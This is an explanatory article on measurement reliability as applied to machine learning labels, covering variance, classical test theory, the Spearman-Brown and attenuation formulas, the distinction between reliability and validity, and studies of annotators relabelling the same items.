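# Reliability as variance across repeated measurements, and its use in judging machine learning labels

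## A label as a measurement, and what it means to repeat it

A measurement procedure is reliable to the extent that repeating it on the same object, under the same conditions, gives the same result. Psychologists and educational testers developed much of the theory of reliability for examinations and questionnaires, and physical scientists have corresponding terms for instruments. The theory also applies to the labels used to train and test machine learning systems, because labeling is a procedure that someone could repeat. A person looks at a photograph, a sentence or a chatbot's answer and records a category or a score.

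### Labelled data and the test set

An item is the thing being labeled, and an annotator is the person or model that labels it. For example, the creators of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that shaped computer vision research in the 2010s, took category names from a database of English nouns and searched the photo site Flickr for each name. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to decide whether each photograph showed the category. Hardt and Recht report in their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) that about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part over several years.

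Dataset builders usually divide the labelled items into a training set and a test set. During training, a program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels in the training set. Researchers hold back the test set to see how the model does on items that were not used in training. In what may be the first use of such a split, around 1960, the computer scientist Woody Bledsoe used handwritten characters from 40 people for training and from another 10 for testing. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends.

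A test uses its labels as the standard for judging a model. The most common score, accuracy, is the share of test items on which the model's output matches the recorded label. A model that matches 950 labels out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 95 per cent, and every mismatch lowers its score, even when the label is wrong. If the annotators repeated the work and 30 of those labels changed, the same model could score as low as 92 per cent or as high as 98 per cent. The usual statistics for a test score account for chance in which items were included in the test set. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* points out that these statistics do not explicitly consider the labels as a source of uncertainty.

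### Variance between repeated measurements

*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) gives five weights that British Museum staff obtained for the same fragment of a torc, an ancient neck ring, after conservators had cleaned it: 87.2, 87.47, 87.37, 88.1 and 88.1 grams. The readings span 0.9 grams, although the fragment has only one mass.

Variance measures that spread. The mean of the five readings is 87.65 grams. The first reading differs from the mean by 0.45 grams and the second by 0.18. The variance is the sum of the five squared differences divided by four, which is 0.18 square grams. (Statisticians divide by one less than the number of readings because readings tend to lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of an endless series.) The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 0.42 grams. Both would be zero if all five readings were the same.

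For Hardt and Recht, reliability is about how much the results differ when someone measures one object several times without changing the conditions. They treat each measurement as a random variable, a quantity whose value depends partly on chance. Reliability then concerns the variance between independent, identically distributed measurements, which is why they draw an analogy between it and the statistical notion of variance. A large variance means low reliability, so Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, compare reliability with precision, which in statistics is the inverse of variance.

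In the definition, "identically distributed" means that each possible result has the same probability in every repetition. This fails if the annotator receives new instructions between repetitions. "Independent" means that one result has no influence on the next. Repeated weighings on a balance easily meet this requirement, but an annotator may remember yesterday's answer and repeat it, in which case the variance is small partly because of memory.

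Coding "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 gives categorical labels a mean and a variance, like those of repeated weighings. Suppose that an annotator, asked repeatedly whether a comment is toxic, would answer "yes" with probability *p*. The variance of the answers is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the answer never changes and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. For any two independent repetitions with the same distribution, the average squared difference is twice the variance. With labels of 0 and 1, the squared difference is 1 when the labels disagree and 0 when they agree, so the chance of disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.8, the variance is 0.16 and two repetitions disagree 32 per cent of the time. Researchers with many items can therefore estimate the average variance from only two labels per item, by halving the rate at which the pairs disagree.

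The definition applies to one object at a time. Whether a standard deviation of 0.42 grams is large depends on how much the objects under study differ from one another. The reliability coefficient of classical test theory compares these two kinds of variation.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement can repeat perfectly and still be wrong. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms heavy, a 70-kilogram person who steps on it five times will get 72 each time. The readings have zero variance, so the scale is perfectly reliable, but they are all wrong. More readings would not help, because their average would also be 72. To find the error, the owner needs other evidence, such as a second scale or an object of known weight.

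This scale lacks validity. A measurement is valid if it captures the concept its designers want it to capture. Jacobs and Wallach, borrowing their wording from earlier political scientists, summarize reliability as "can it be repeated?" and validity as "is it right?" Their example is a person's height, where each reading equals the true height plus an error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. The errors roughly average out when height is measured with a ruler, but not when people report their own height on dating sites, because both men and women overstate it, men more often and by more.

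Reliability is about variance, but Hardt and Recht resist equating validity with bias, the statistician's term for an error that does not average out, because no simple formal criterion establishes validity and in practice it rests largely on expertise and judgement. Labels can be reliable without being valid. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, counts any new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years as reoffending. Two clerks with the same arrest records would presumably produce almost identical labels. But Jacobs and Wallach object that some arrests are false and many crimes lead to no arrest, and Hardt and Recht add that arrests depend on whom the police watch. The label records arrests rather than reoffending, so collecting more such labels only teaches a model to predict arrests better.

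Poor reliability makes validity hard to establish. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who received 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teachers do change from year to year, but a 90-point difference is too large to explain that way, so at least one of the scores must be far from the teacher's actual effectiveness.

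Repeated labelling gives direct evidence about reliability but only indirect evidence about validity. A single label is a poor guide to the right answer if annotators give different labels each time, but even if they always give the same label, they may share a mistake.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

The definition leaves open which conditions must be identical. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a careful vocabulary for this, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM's entry *Repeatability condition of measurement* lists the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with measurements repeated over a short period. Repeatability is the closeness of results under those conditions. Reproducibility, defined in the entry *Measurement reproducibility*, is the closeness of results when conditions such as the location,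 operator or measuring system differ. JCGM adds that a specification should include, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

The torc illustrates both. In 2021 a member of the museum's staff weighed it twice on a pocket scale and twice on a bench scale. The pocket readings differ by 0.10 grams and the bench readings agree. The averages for the two scales differ by 0.68 grams, so most of the spread in these four readings came from changing the instrument. Museum records also contain two readings of about 92 grams, at least one of them from before a treatment in 1991 that removed dirt and corrosion. Adding those two to the other five raises the variance from 0.18 to 4.6 square grams. Most of that increase is not measurement error, because the torc had lost material in between.

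The bench scale's perfect agreement may also be a result of rounding. It reads to one decimal place and the pocket scale reads to two, so a difference of a few hundredths of a gram would not show on the bench scale. A yes-or-no label is much coarser than either scale's readings, so an annotator who leans slightly towards "yes" both times leaves the same record as one who has no doubt.

Belz (2022), in *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP*, draws two practical rules from the vocabulary. Researchers should report the name and value of each condition, because a figure for repeatability or reproducibility can't be interpreted without them. They should also measure repeatability before reproducibility where possible, because the spread under unchanged conditions is the baseline, and only the spread beyond it shows the effect of changing a condition. *QRA++* (2025) builds on the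 same definitions and extends the approach from single scores to system rankings and experimental conclusions.

It is hard to hold conditions identical, even without human judgement. Belz collected eight scores for one program that grades essays by language learners, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Four came from teams trying to match the original conditions as closely as they could, and they ranged from 0.680 to 0.726. One researcher changed only the computing environment, which few people would think to record, and the score from the same code went from 0.680 to 0.722.

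Metrologists disagree over whether assigning a category counts as measurement. In comments on a draft of the next edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), one contributor proposed counting categories as a kind of quantity. The drafters refused, saying that this "contradicts a century-long tradition", and the draft uses a separate term, "examination", for assigning categories. The next edition went to ballot in April 2026. The dispute is more about words than practice, since one can repeat an examination, just like a weighing, and check whether the result stays the same.

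### What could stay the same for a label

The recorded conditions for a label should include at least the item, the instructions, the annotator, the interface and the day. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2023) similarly lists the people, the concept, the questions asked and the labelling tools as factors that can affect a judgement.

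The item is the easiest part of a measurement to hold fixed, since an annotator can see exactly the same pixels in a digital image a year later. Its context is less stable. A mild insult may look worse after twenty polite comments than after twenty threats, so the order of the items is also a condition of the measurement.

Researchers can reuse labeling instructions word for word if the original builders kept them. Often they did not, and Hardt and Recht complain that many datasets lack details of how they were created. These details matter because small choices in the procedure can have large effects. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set, they found that the accuracy of even the best models was highly sensitive to minor details of how they cleaned the data. Interface details, such as the size of the image on the screen or a "not sure" button, may also change some answers even when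 the written question stays the same.

Strict repeatability requires the same annotator and a short interval between labels. But a person who sees an item again after five minutes is likely to remember the first answer, and then the two labels are not independent. A longer interval weakens the memory but allows practice, fatigue or a change of mind to affect the second label. Metrologists have a category between repeatability and reproducibility that comes close to this case. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* calls it intermediate precision. The procedure and place stay the same, the repetitions extend over a long time, and other conditions may change.

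Having a different annotator repeat the labelling prevents memory of the first label from affecting the second, but introduces differences in skill and opinion. In an estimate of human error on ImageNet, one annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with an error rate of 5.1 per cent. A second practised on 100 and then labelled 258, with an error rate of 12 per cent. We cannot tell how much of the difference came from the annotator, the amount of practice or the choice of images, because all three changed together.

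Lee and Harris (2025) state in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that there is no universally correct definition of a replication, that whatever the investigator allows to vary becomes a source of error, and that the right choice of what to vary depends on the intended use of the scores. A hospital that relies on one radiologist may want to know whether that radiologist would read the same scan the same way next month. The builder of a public test set usually needs more than one person's consistency, because users of the set will take its labels to be what any competent annotator would have given.

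Studies of labels differ in what they hold fixed. When the same annotator labels the same items again, the day changes and memory of the earlier labels may affect the new ones. When several annotators label the same items, the person changes but the instructions and interface normally do not. Relabelling a whole dataset tends to change the people, the date and any details of the procedure that nobody recorded. A language model can receive the same item and instructions a thousand times within an hour, with no memory of its earlier answers, which brings it closer than any human annotator to the metrologists' conditions for repeatability.

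## Theory: error variance and the reliability coefficient

The statistical theory of reliability began with a problem about correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman was starting his research on intelligence. According to *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* (Traub, 1997), he noticed that independent measurements of the same person's mental ability varied at random, or in his word "accidentally". He saw that this variation must bring the correlation between any two measured quantities closer to zero, so even two abilities that always go together will look loosely related if the tests for them are noisy.

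Spearman first criticized Karl Pearson, a leading statistician, who had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers in both physical and mental traits. Spearman argued that noise had lowered the figure for mental traits, and he used his own formula to raise it to 0.8. Pearson replied that the formula was "clearly wrong", because it could produce correlations above 1. He added that Spearman must have employed "the most incompetent observers" if two of them had agreed with a correlation of only 0.22. Spearman published a proof of the formula in 1907.

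Novick (1965) stated the theory formally much later, in *The Axioms and Principal Results of Classical Test Theory*. He showed that its supposed axioms about error follow from a rule for sampling people and their scores, plus the assumption that each person's score is a random variable with a finite, positive variance. The standard book-length treatment is Lord and Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968).

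### From a definition to a ratio

Suppose that annotators rate the quality of a chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. Their ratings measure the answers, whereas an examination measures the people who respond. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the classical model by attaching the true value to the item, here the answer, instead of the annotator.

Let *X* be the rating that an answer receives on one occasion. If someone could repeat the rating endlessly, with each repetition independent of the others, the average would settle on a fixed number. The theory defines that number as the answer's true score, *T*, and defines the error, *E*, as the difference between the rating and the true score:

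*X* = *T* + *E*

No data could contradict this equation, since *E* is whatever is left over. *Klassische Testtheorie*, a German introduction to the subject, explains that the theory starts from formal definitions because defining the two parts by a practical procedure would need unrealistic conditions, such as unlimited repetition under the same circumstances.

Because *T* is the average of *X* over endless repetitions with one answer, the average of *E* over those repetitions is *T* − *T*, which is zero. This holds for good and bad answers alike, so errors are uncorrelated with true scores. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. For any one answer, the deviation of *T* is constant and *E* averages zero, so their product averages zero. The product therefore also averages zero across all answers, and Cov(*T*, *E*) = 0.

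Errors can be uncorrelated with true scores without being independent of them, because the size of the errors can depend on the true score even though their average does not. On a ten-point scale, an answer with a true score of 9.8 cannot be rated far above that score, while an answer with a true score of 5 can be rated well above or below it.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance. Here the covariance is zero, which leaves

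Var(*X*) = Var(*T*) + Var(*E*).

Var(*T*) measures how much the answers' true scores differ. Var(*E*) is the error variance, the spread of repeated ratings around each answer's true score, averaged over the answers. The 0.18 square grams for the torc is the same kind of variance, but for a single object.

A set of only two answers is enough to check the arithmetic. The weak one has a true score of 4 and receives a 3 or a 5 with equal probability. The strong one has a true score of 8 and receives a 7 or a 9. The true scores lie 2 points either side of their mean, so their variance is 4. Every error is 1 point up or down, so the error variance is 1. The four equally likely ratings are 3, 5, 7 and 9, which lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from their mean of 6. Their variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, the sum of the other two. (The divisor is four and not three because these are all the possible outcomes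 and not a sample of them.)

The reliability coefficient is the share of the observed variance that comes from the true scores:

reliability = Var(*T*)/Var(*X*) = Var(*T*)/(Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))

In the example, the reliability coefficient is 4/5, or 0.80. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) describes the same idea as the degree to which differences in scores represent differences between the things measured. The spread of repeated measurements of one object is also called reliability, but it is a different quantity.

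### Parallel measurements

Nobody observes true scores, and the variance of a single set of ratings does not show how much of it is error. A second set can separate the two. Two measurements are parallel if each item has the same true score on both, the error variances are equal, and the errors on one are uncorrelated with the errors on the other. Write them as *X* = *T* + *E* and *X*′ = *T* + *E*′. Their covariance expands into four terms:

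Cov(*X*, *X*′) = Var(*T*) + Cov(*T*, *E*′) + Cov(*E*, *T*) + Cov(*E*, *E*′)

The last three terms are zero, so the covariance is Var(*T*). A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Parallel measurements have equal standard deviations, so that product is Var(*X*), and their correlation is Var(*T*)/Var(*X*), the reliability coefficient.

In the example, two independent ratings of the strong answer are on average 2 points above the overall mean, so the average product of their deviations is 2 × 2 = 4. Ratings of the weak answer are on average 2 points below the mean, which also gives (−2) × (−2) = 4. The covariance is therefore 4, and the correlation is 0.80. The same pairs also give the error variance. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels the true score and leaves *E* − *E*′. This difference has a variance of 2, and the error variance is half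 of that, or 1.

Traub calls the zero value of Cov(*E*, *E*′) a crucial assumption, unlike the zero covariance of error and true score, which holds by construction. The assumption can fail if people remember their errors on one test and repeat them on the next. In 1923 the psychologist Truman Kelley defined reliability as the correlation between "comparable tests", which had to be similar in type and difficulty but different enough that people would not carry remembered errors from one to the other. He objected to estimating reliability by giving the same test twice. Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson raised the same objection in 1937 and thought that a longer gap between tests would not solve the problem, because people would change by different amounts in the meantime.

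Suppose that annotators partly remember their first ratings, so that the errors on the two occasions have a covariance of 0.5. The correlation rises from 0.80 to (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.90, and half the variance of the differences falls from 1 to 0.5. The annotators look twice as precise as they are, and we cannot detect the mistake from the two columns of ratings alone.

Using two different annotators avoids the shared memory, but the two must then be parallel, meaning that they are equally consistent and their long-run averages match on every answer. If one always scores a point higher than the other, the correlation does not change, even though their true scores differ. Lee and Harris note that a later extension of the theory relaxes this requirement by treating the replications as random draws from a larger set of acceptable conditions, such as a pool of annotators.

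### The standard error of measurement

The square root of the error variance is the standard error of measurement. It is in the same units as the ratings. Since the error variance is the part of Var(*X*) that does not come from true scores, a researcher can calculate the standard error from two commonly published figures, the standard deviation of the scores and the reliability coefficient:

standard error of measurement = SD(*X*) × √(1 − reliability)

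For the quality ratings, the standard error is √5 × √0.20 = 1 point. The *Reliability* chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement applies the formula to a benchmark on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error is 1.58 points, so an interval of about 3.2 points either side of a model's score should contain its true score 95 per cent of the time. Comparing two models requires a wider margin, because both scores contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 1.58, or 2.24 points, and two models with the same true score will differ by more than about 4.4 points in one comparison out of twenty. A reliability of 0.90 is therefore not enough to settle the order of two models whose scores are 3 points apart.

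A single standard error for a whole dataset is an average. Suppose that half the chatbot's answers are clear cases with an error variance of 0.25 and half are borderline cases with an error variance of 1.75. The overall error variance is still 1, but the standard errors are 0.5 points for the clear cases and 1.3 for the borderline ones. Lee and Harris describe a conditional standard error of measurement, which is calculated separately for each level of true score or each person. In labelling, it would show which items need more ratings.

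### How noise weakens a correlation

Spearman's formula follows from the same algebra. Suppose that a researcher has ratings of quality, *X*, and ratings of politeness, *Y*, for the same answers. If the errors in *X* are unrelated to the errors in *Y* and to the true scores for politeness, and likewise the other way round, they add nothing to the covariance. Cov(*X*, *Y*) is then the covariance of the true scores. But the errors do enlarge the standard deviations by which the covariance is divided. The standard deviation of the true scores for quality is only √reliability times that of the ratings, and the same holds for politeness. The result is

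observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *X* × reliability of *Y*).

Random measurement error weakens the observed correlation between two variables. Psychologists call this attenuation, and they correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If quality and politeness have a true correlation of 0.5 and both sets of ratings have a reliability of 0.80, the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of 0.40. The formula would give Spearman's correction from 0.5 to 0.8 if both sets of measurements had a reliability of 0.625.

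George Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* includes a short derivation of attenuation and warns that collecting more observations does not remove it. A million answers with one noisy rating each would give a very precise estimate of 0.40. To get closer to 0.5, the researcher has to reduce the error in each rating or apply the correction for attenuation.

The formula also sets a ceiling on how well an automatic scorer can match human ratings. Suppose a program's scores equal the true scores exactly. Its reliability and its true correlation with the humans are both 1, so its observed correlation with single human ratings is √0.80, or 0.89. Two human ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.80. A program can therefore correlate better with one human than another human does, even if it detects nothing that people miss, because its scores contain less random error.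 The square root of the reliability is the correlation between observed and true scores, and psychologists have called it the index of reliability since the 1920s.

Pearson was right that the correction can give impossible values. An observed correlation of 0.70 with estimated reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.70 becomes 1.08 after correction. Spearman answered that sampling error in the estimates could explain such values, and recommended setting them to 1. This convention is workable, but a corrected value above 1 can also mean that the reliability estimates are too low for the data at hand, or that the errors are not independent.

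William Brown, another psychologist, based a better objection on the second possibility. He doubted that errors were random, and pointed out that if they were, two parallel measurements of each of two traits should give the same covariance between the first pair as between the second pair. In 1913 he reported results that he took as evidence against random error. According to Traub, Spearman's defence was that the correction had only ever applied to accidental errors. If something such as an illness affected both of a person's tests on the same day, the investigator should use a better experimental design. Similarly, when one annotator rates an answer's quality and politeness in one sitting, a moment of irritation can lower both ratings. The shared error inflates the observed correlation, and dividing by the square root inflates it further.

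### Averaging several ratings

Astronomers averaged their observations long before psychologists did. In 1755 the mathematician Thomas Simpson wrote to the president of the Royal Society that some prominent people still thought one careful observation was as good as the mean of many. He answered them by treating each error as a draw from a probability distribution, which let him calculate the benefit of averaging.

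For parallel ratings the calculation is short. Averaging *k* of them leaves the true score unchanged and divides the error variance by *k*. With three ratings per answer, the error variance in the example falls from 1 to 1/3, and the reliability of the average is 4/(4 + 1/3), or 0.92. In terms of the reliability of a single rating, the general rule is

reliability of the average = *k* × reliability/(1 + (*k* − 1) × reliability).

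This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Spearman and Brown derived it separately and published it in adjacent articles in 1910. It was originally used to work out the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its two halves, in which case *k* is 2.

Test designers usually increase *k* by adding questions. The Stanford chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a 50-question benchmark whose reliability of 0.80 would rise to 0.89 with 100 questions and 0.94 with 200. Here the models are the objects of measurement, and each question is a noisy measurement of a model's ability. The chapter puts the reliability of one graded response at about 0.09. The formula then gives about 0.91 for 100 questions, so a benchmark can rank models fairly consistently even though a single question provides little information about them.

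Dataset builders can solve the formula for the number of ratings they need to buy to reach a target reliability. The formula applies to averages of parallel ratings, and majority votes on categories need a different calculation. It also assumes that errors are independent from one rating to the next. If an ambiguous instruction leads every annotator to mark down answers that contain code, more ratings will not remove that shared error, which becomes part of the true score in the formula.

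### The same annotators on a narrower set of items

The same annotators now rate a different set of answers, from which a developer has removed the obviously good and obviously bad ones. The true scores are 5 and 7 instead of 4 and 8, so their variance is 1. The annotators still make errors of 1 point up or down, so the possible ratings are 4, 6, 6 and 8, with a variance of 2. The reliability coefficient, 1 divided by 2, falls from 0.80 to 0.50 even though the annotators are as consistent as before.

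| Ratings averaged | Error variance | Standard error | Reliability, true variance 4 | Reliability, true variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Reaching the same reliability takes twelve ratings per answer on the narrower set, compared with three on the wider one. Anyone who wants to rank the answers needs those extra ratings, because telling a 5 from a 7 is harder than telling a 4 from an 8. But a reader who saw only the two coefficients might wrongly conclude that the second group of annotators had been careless.

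The coefficient can also be misleadingly high. If the developer adds enough gibberish and excellent answers to raise the true variance to 16, the reliability of a single rating becomes 16/17, or 0.94, even though the annotators are no better at judging the ordinary answers that the developer cares about. The mix of answers may also change over time without anyone intending it. As chatbots improve, weak answers disappear from the pool, the true scores bunch near the top of the scale, and the coefficient tends to fall.

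*Quantifying Reliability in Movement Science* states that the reliability of a physical performance test depends on the protocol and the population as well as the instrument. A strength test may be highly reliable when a trained assessor gives it after a standard warm-up, and much less reliable in a busy clinic. For labels, the items are the population, so a coefficient from one dataset may not apply to another, even with the same annotators and instructions.

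The error variance changes less from group to group than the coefficient does, but it can still change. Lee and Harris describe the standard error of measurement as relatively insensitive to the group of people tested. In the example, the standard error stays at 1 point because the errors were the same size for every answer. If the developer had kept mainly borderline answers, on which annotators waver more, the error variance would have risen as the true variance fell, and the coefficient would have dropped below 0.50.

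### Is reliability variance, and validity bias?

Hardt and Recht's analogy between reliability and variance is literally true of the error variance. The reliability coefficient, however, is a ratio of two variances, and it can change independently of the error variance. The two sets of answers above have the same error variance but different coefficients. Conversely, a true variance of 16 with an error variance of 4 gives 0.80 again, although the standard error is now 2 points instead of 1. Multiplying every rating by ten makes the error variance a hundred times larger and leaves the coefficient unchanged.

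A measure can have zero error variance and still have no defined reliability coefficient. Poldrack (2020), in *Working with Data*, notes that one could make a "perfectly reliable" personality test by recording the same number for everybody, whatever their answers. The test is reliable in the sense that its results would repeat exactly, so its error variance is zero. But the true scores also have zero variance, so the coefficient is 0/0, which is undefined. Similarly, an annotator who rates every answer 7 would be perfectly consistent when repeating the work, but the ratings would be useless for telling answers apart.

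The other half of the analogy treats validity as the absence of bias. Statisticians split the average squared distance between a measurement and the correct value into two parts, the variance and the square of the bias. *Pragmatic Social Measurement* (Lauderdale, 2022) matches reliability to the variance and validity to the total squared error, so a measure can be invalid because of bias, noise, or both. This is more exact than matching validity to bias alone, and it explains why a very noisy measure can't be valid even when its errors average out.

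The classical true score does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it is the average of repeated measurements rather than the correct value. A chapter also called *Reliability*, in an online psychometrics textbook, describes the name as "something of a misnomer", since flaws in the instrument affect the true score. If all annotators rate a point too high, like the bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy, every true score rises by a point and the coefficient stays the same. Lee and Harris likewise rule out what they call the platonic interpretation, in which the true score is the real amount of whatever the test is meant to measure.

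A bias that differs between items can even increase reliability. Suppose that the correct quality scores are 4 and 8, as in the first example, but that annotators add a point for long answers and subtract a point for short ones. Half the answers at each quality level are long, so length is unrelated to quality. The true scores are now 3, 5, 7 and 9, with a variance of 5. The error variance is still 1, so the coefficient rises from 0.80 to 5/6, or 0.83, but the average squared distance from the correct score doubles from 1 to 2. A developer who chose between two sets of instructions by their reliability coefficients would therefore pick the set that led annotators to favor long answers.

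In that example the bias averages zero across the dataset, which makes it hard to detect. With a single rating per answer, even someone who knew the correct scores would see only a scatter of mistakes in both directions. Lauderdale warns that researchers can't distinguish biases specific to each unit from the variability of repeated measurement unless they measure individual units more than once. Even then, as with the bathroom scale, they need independent evidence of the correct score to find the bias.

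Chew and colleagues use "true" in a sense closer to the everyday one. Their model assumes a true label for each item and includes in the error a component for the item's difficulty, which can lead even skilled and attentive annotators to the wrong label. That component does not average to zero when people label the same item repeatedly, so in the classical model it would belong to the true score and count towards reliability. Applying the classical formulas to Chew and colleagues' version of the error would therefore give the wrong answer, because those formulas assume that error averages to zero over repetitions.

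All of this assumes that a correct value exists. The mass of a torc does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it is much less clear that a chatbot's answer has a correct quality score for raters to detect. Lauderdale describes measurement in the social sciences as partly deciding what the concept is. We can treat "democracy" as a hidden property of countries that causes them to hold elections, or as a summary of the elections and other practices we observe. If a concept means only the result of the measurement procedure, the bias is zero by definition and nobody can criticise the procedure for missing its target. Lauderdale prefers to keep in mind an ideal that is separate from the procedure, even when that ideal is a human invention.

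The theory is also difficult to apply when annotators disagree because their values differ. Chew and colleagues extend their model to tasks such as identifying hate speech, where the true label may differ from one annotator to another. On a ten-point scale of offensiveness, half of a population might consistently rate a joke 2 and the other half 8. If each repetition draws a new person, the joke's true score is 5, a rating nobody gave, and under the theory the whole difference between the two groups is error. It is doubtful whether a rating of 8 is really a 3-point mistake, even though the arithmetic is correct.

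Bias cannot be calculated for unordered categories, such as foot, bicycle and car, because they cannot be subtracted from one another. For these labels, Lauderdale allows error to be defined only as a mismatch with the correct category. The categories also cannot be averaged, so the labels have no true score and annotators' errors have no direction. Yes-or-no labels can be averaged and subtracted when coded as 0 and 1, although researchers usually summarise them with measures of agreement.

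### When to report which figure

The error variance, or its square root, the standard error, is the right figure for someone who has to act on a single label. If a company blocks every answer rated below 4, it needs to know how often a repeated rating would fall on the other side of that cutoff, and the standard error helps it estimate this. The error variance is also better than the reliability coefficient for checking whether new instructions have made annotators more consistent, particularly if the items have changed as well. However, both the error variance and the standard error depend on the units, so a standard error of 1 point on a ten-point scale cannot be compared directly with one of 8 points on a hundred-point scale.

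The reliability coefficient is suited to ranking items or relating their ratings to another variable, because both depend on how large the noise is relative to the differences between items. The attenuation formula and the Spearman-Brown formula both use the coefficient as an input. Because it has no units, researchers can also use it to compare two rating scales, provided that annotators used both on the same items.

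Publishing the coefficient with the standard deviation of the ratings serves both purposes. From a reliability of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 2.24 points, a reader can calculate that the error variance is 1, which the coefficient alone would not reveal. If the reader's own ratings have a variance of only 2, and the annotators make errors of a similar size on the new items, the expected reliability is 1 − 1/2, or 0.50.

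## The same annotator labelling the same item twice

Human labelling comes closest to the repeated measurements of classical test theory when the same people label the same items twice with the same instructions. Such checks are rare in language research. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found that only 56 papers in an archive of more than 80,000 report one.

### Four language tasks, two weeks apart

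Abercrombie and colleagues also ran a relabelling experiment on 50 items from each of four published English datasets, choosing items on which the original annotators had disagreed a lot. Two of the tasks were social. In one, annotators decide whether a text is offensive, and in the other, whether its sentiment is positive, negative or objective. The other two tasks were linguistic. In textual entailment, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decide whether an expression refers to something, which the "it" in "it is raining", for example, does not.

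The researchers recruited crowdworkers in the United States who spoke English as a first language and had a perfect approval record on Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Thirty people began the first task, and 16 completed all four tasks in both rounds, which were two weeks apart. On average, they repeated their own label 74.2 per cent of the time, while two different annotators agreed 66.7 per cent of the time.

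| Task | Agreement with oneself (%) | Agreement with others (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4 | 68.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 69.2 | 63.6 | 5.6 |
| Textual entailment | 72.6 | 58.6 | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 80.5 | 76.2 | 4.3 |
| All four | 74.2 | 66.7 | 7.5 |

Every annotator was inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. The least consistent repeated 67.5 per cent of their labels and the most consistent only 81.5 per cent. These percentages overstate their consistency, because someone who picks between two labels at random will match an earlier choice half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.23 when annotators were compared with themselves and only 0.04 when they were compared with each other.

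These figures describe difficult items, and self-agreement on a whole dataset would probably be higher. However, the result is not limited to one sample. Abercrombie and colleagues cite an earlier study of hate speech labels, with a similar gap and the same recruitment site, in which self-agreement was 74.5 per cent.

On the offensive language task, 25.6 per cent of labels changed. We would expect about this rate if annotators gave their usual answer to every item about 85 per cent of the time, or if they were completely certain about half the items and tossed a coin for the rest. Telling these two cases apart would take at least four rounds of labelling.

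### A lower limit on disagreement between annotators

Self-agreement helps explain why different annotators disagree. Suppose one annotator would call a comment offensive with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6. If each labelled the comment twice, the first would change the label 32 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent, an average of 40 per cent. The two would disagree with each other 44 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6). The extra 4 percentage points are the square of the difference between their probabilities, (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04.

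With two possible labels, the rate at which two annotators disagree on an item equals the average rate at which they disagree with themselves, plus the squared difference between their probabilities of choosing a given label. With three or more labels, the second term is half the sum of the squared differences. Squares cannot be negative, so two annotators disagree at least as often as they disagree with themselves on average, and exactly that often if their probabilities are identical.

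In the experiment, different annotators disagreed with each other 33.3 per cent of the time, and single annotators disagreed with themselves 25.8 per cent of the time. If the two rounds were independent and nobody's views changed, about three-quarters of the disagreement between annotators was noise that also appears when one person labels the same item twice, and the remaining 7.5 points reflect lasting differences between people.

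The largest lasting differences were in textual entailment, where they account for a third of the disagreement. Researchers usually treat that task as objective, and Abercrombie and colleagues had expected the social tasks to be more subjective than the linguistic ones. With 16 annotators and 50 items per task, the order of the tasks is uncertain. In pairwise tests of self-agreement, the only significant difference was between sentiment and anaphora.

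### The two-by-two matrix

If noise can be separated from lasting differences across a whole dataset, it may also be possible to separate them for single items. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a matrix that sorts items by whether annotators' agreement with themselves and with each other is high or low. When both are high, the item is straightforward. When annotators repeat their own labels but disagree with each other, the item is subjective and the labels probably reflect different but defensible views. When both are low, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators did poor work.

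The fourth combination, in which annotators agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels, should be uncommon. It could result from systematic errors, or from a whole population changing its mind between rounds, as might happen after an event like the #MeToo movement.

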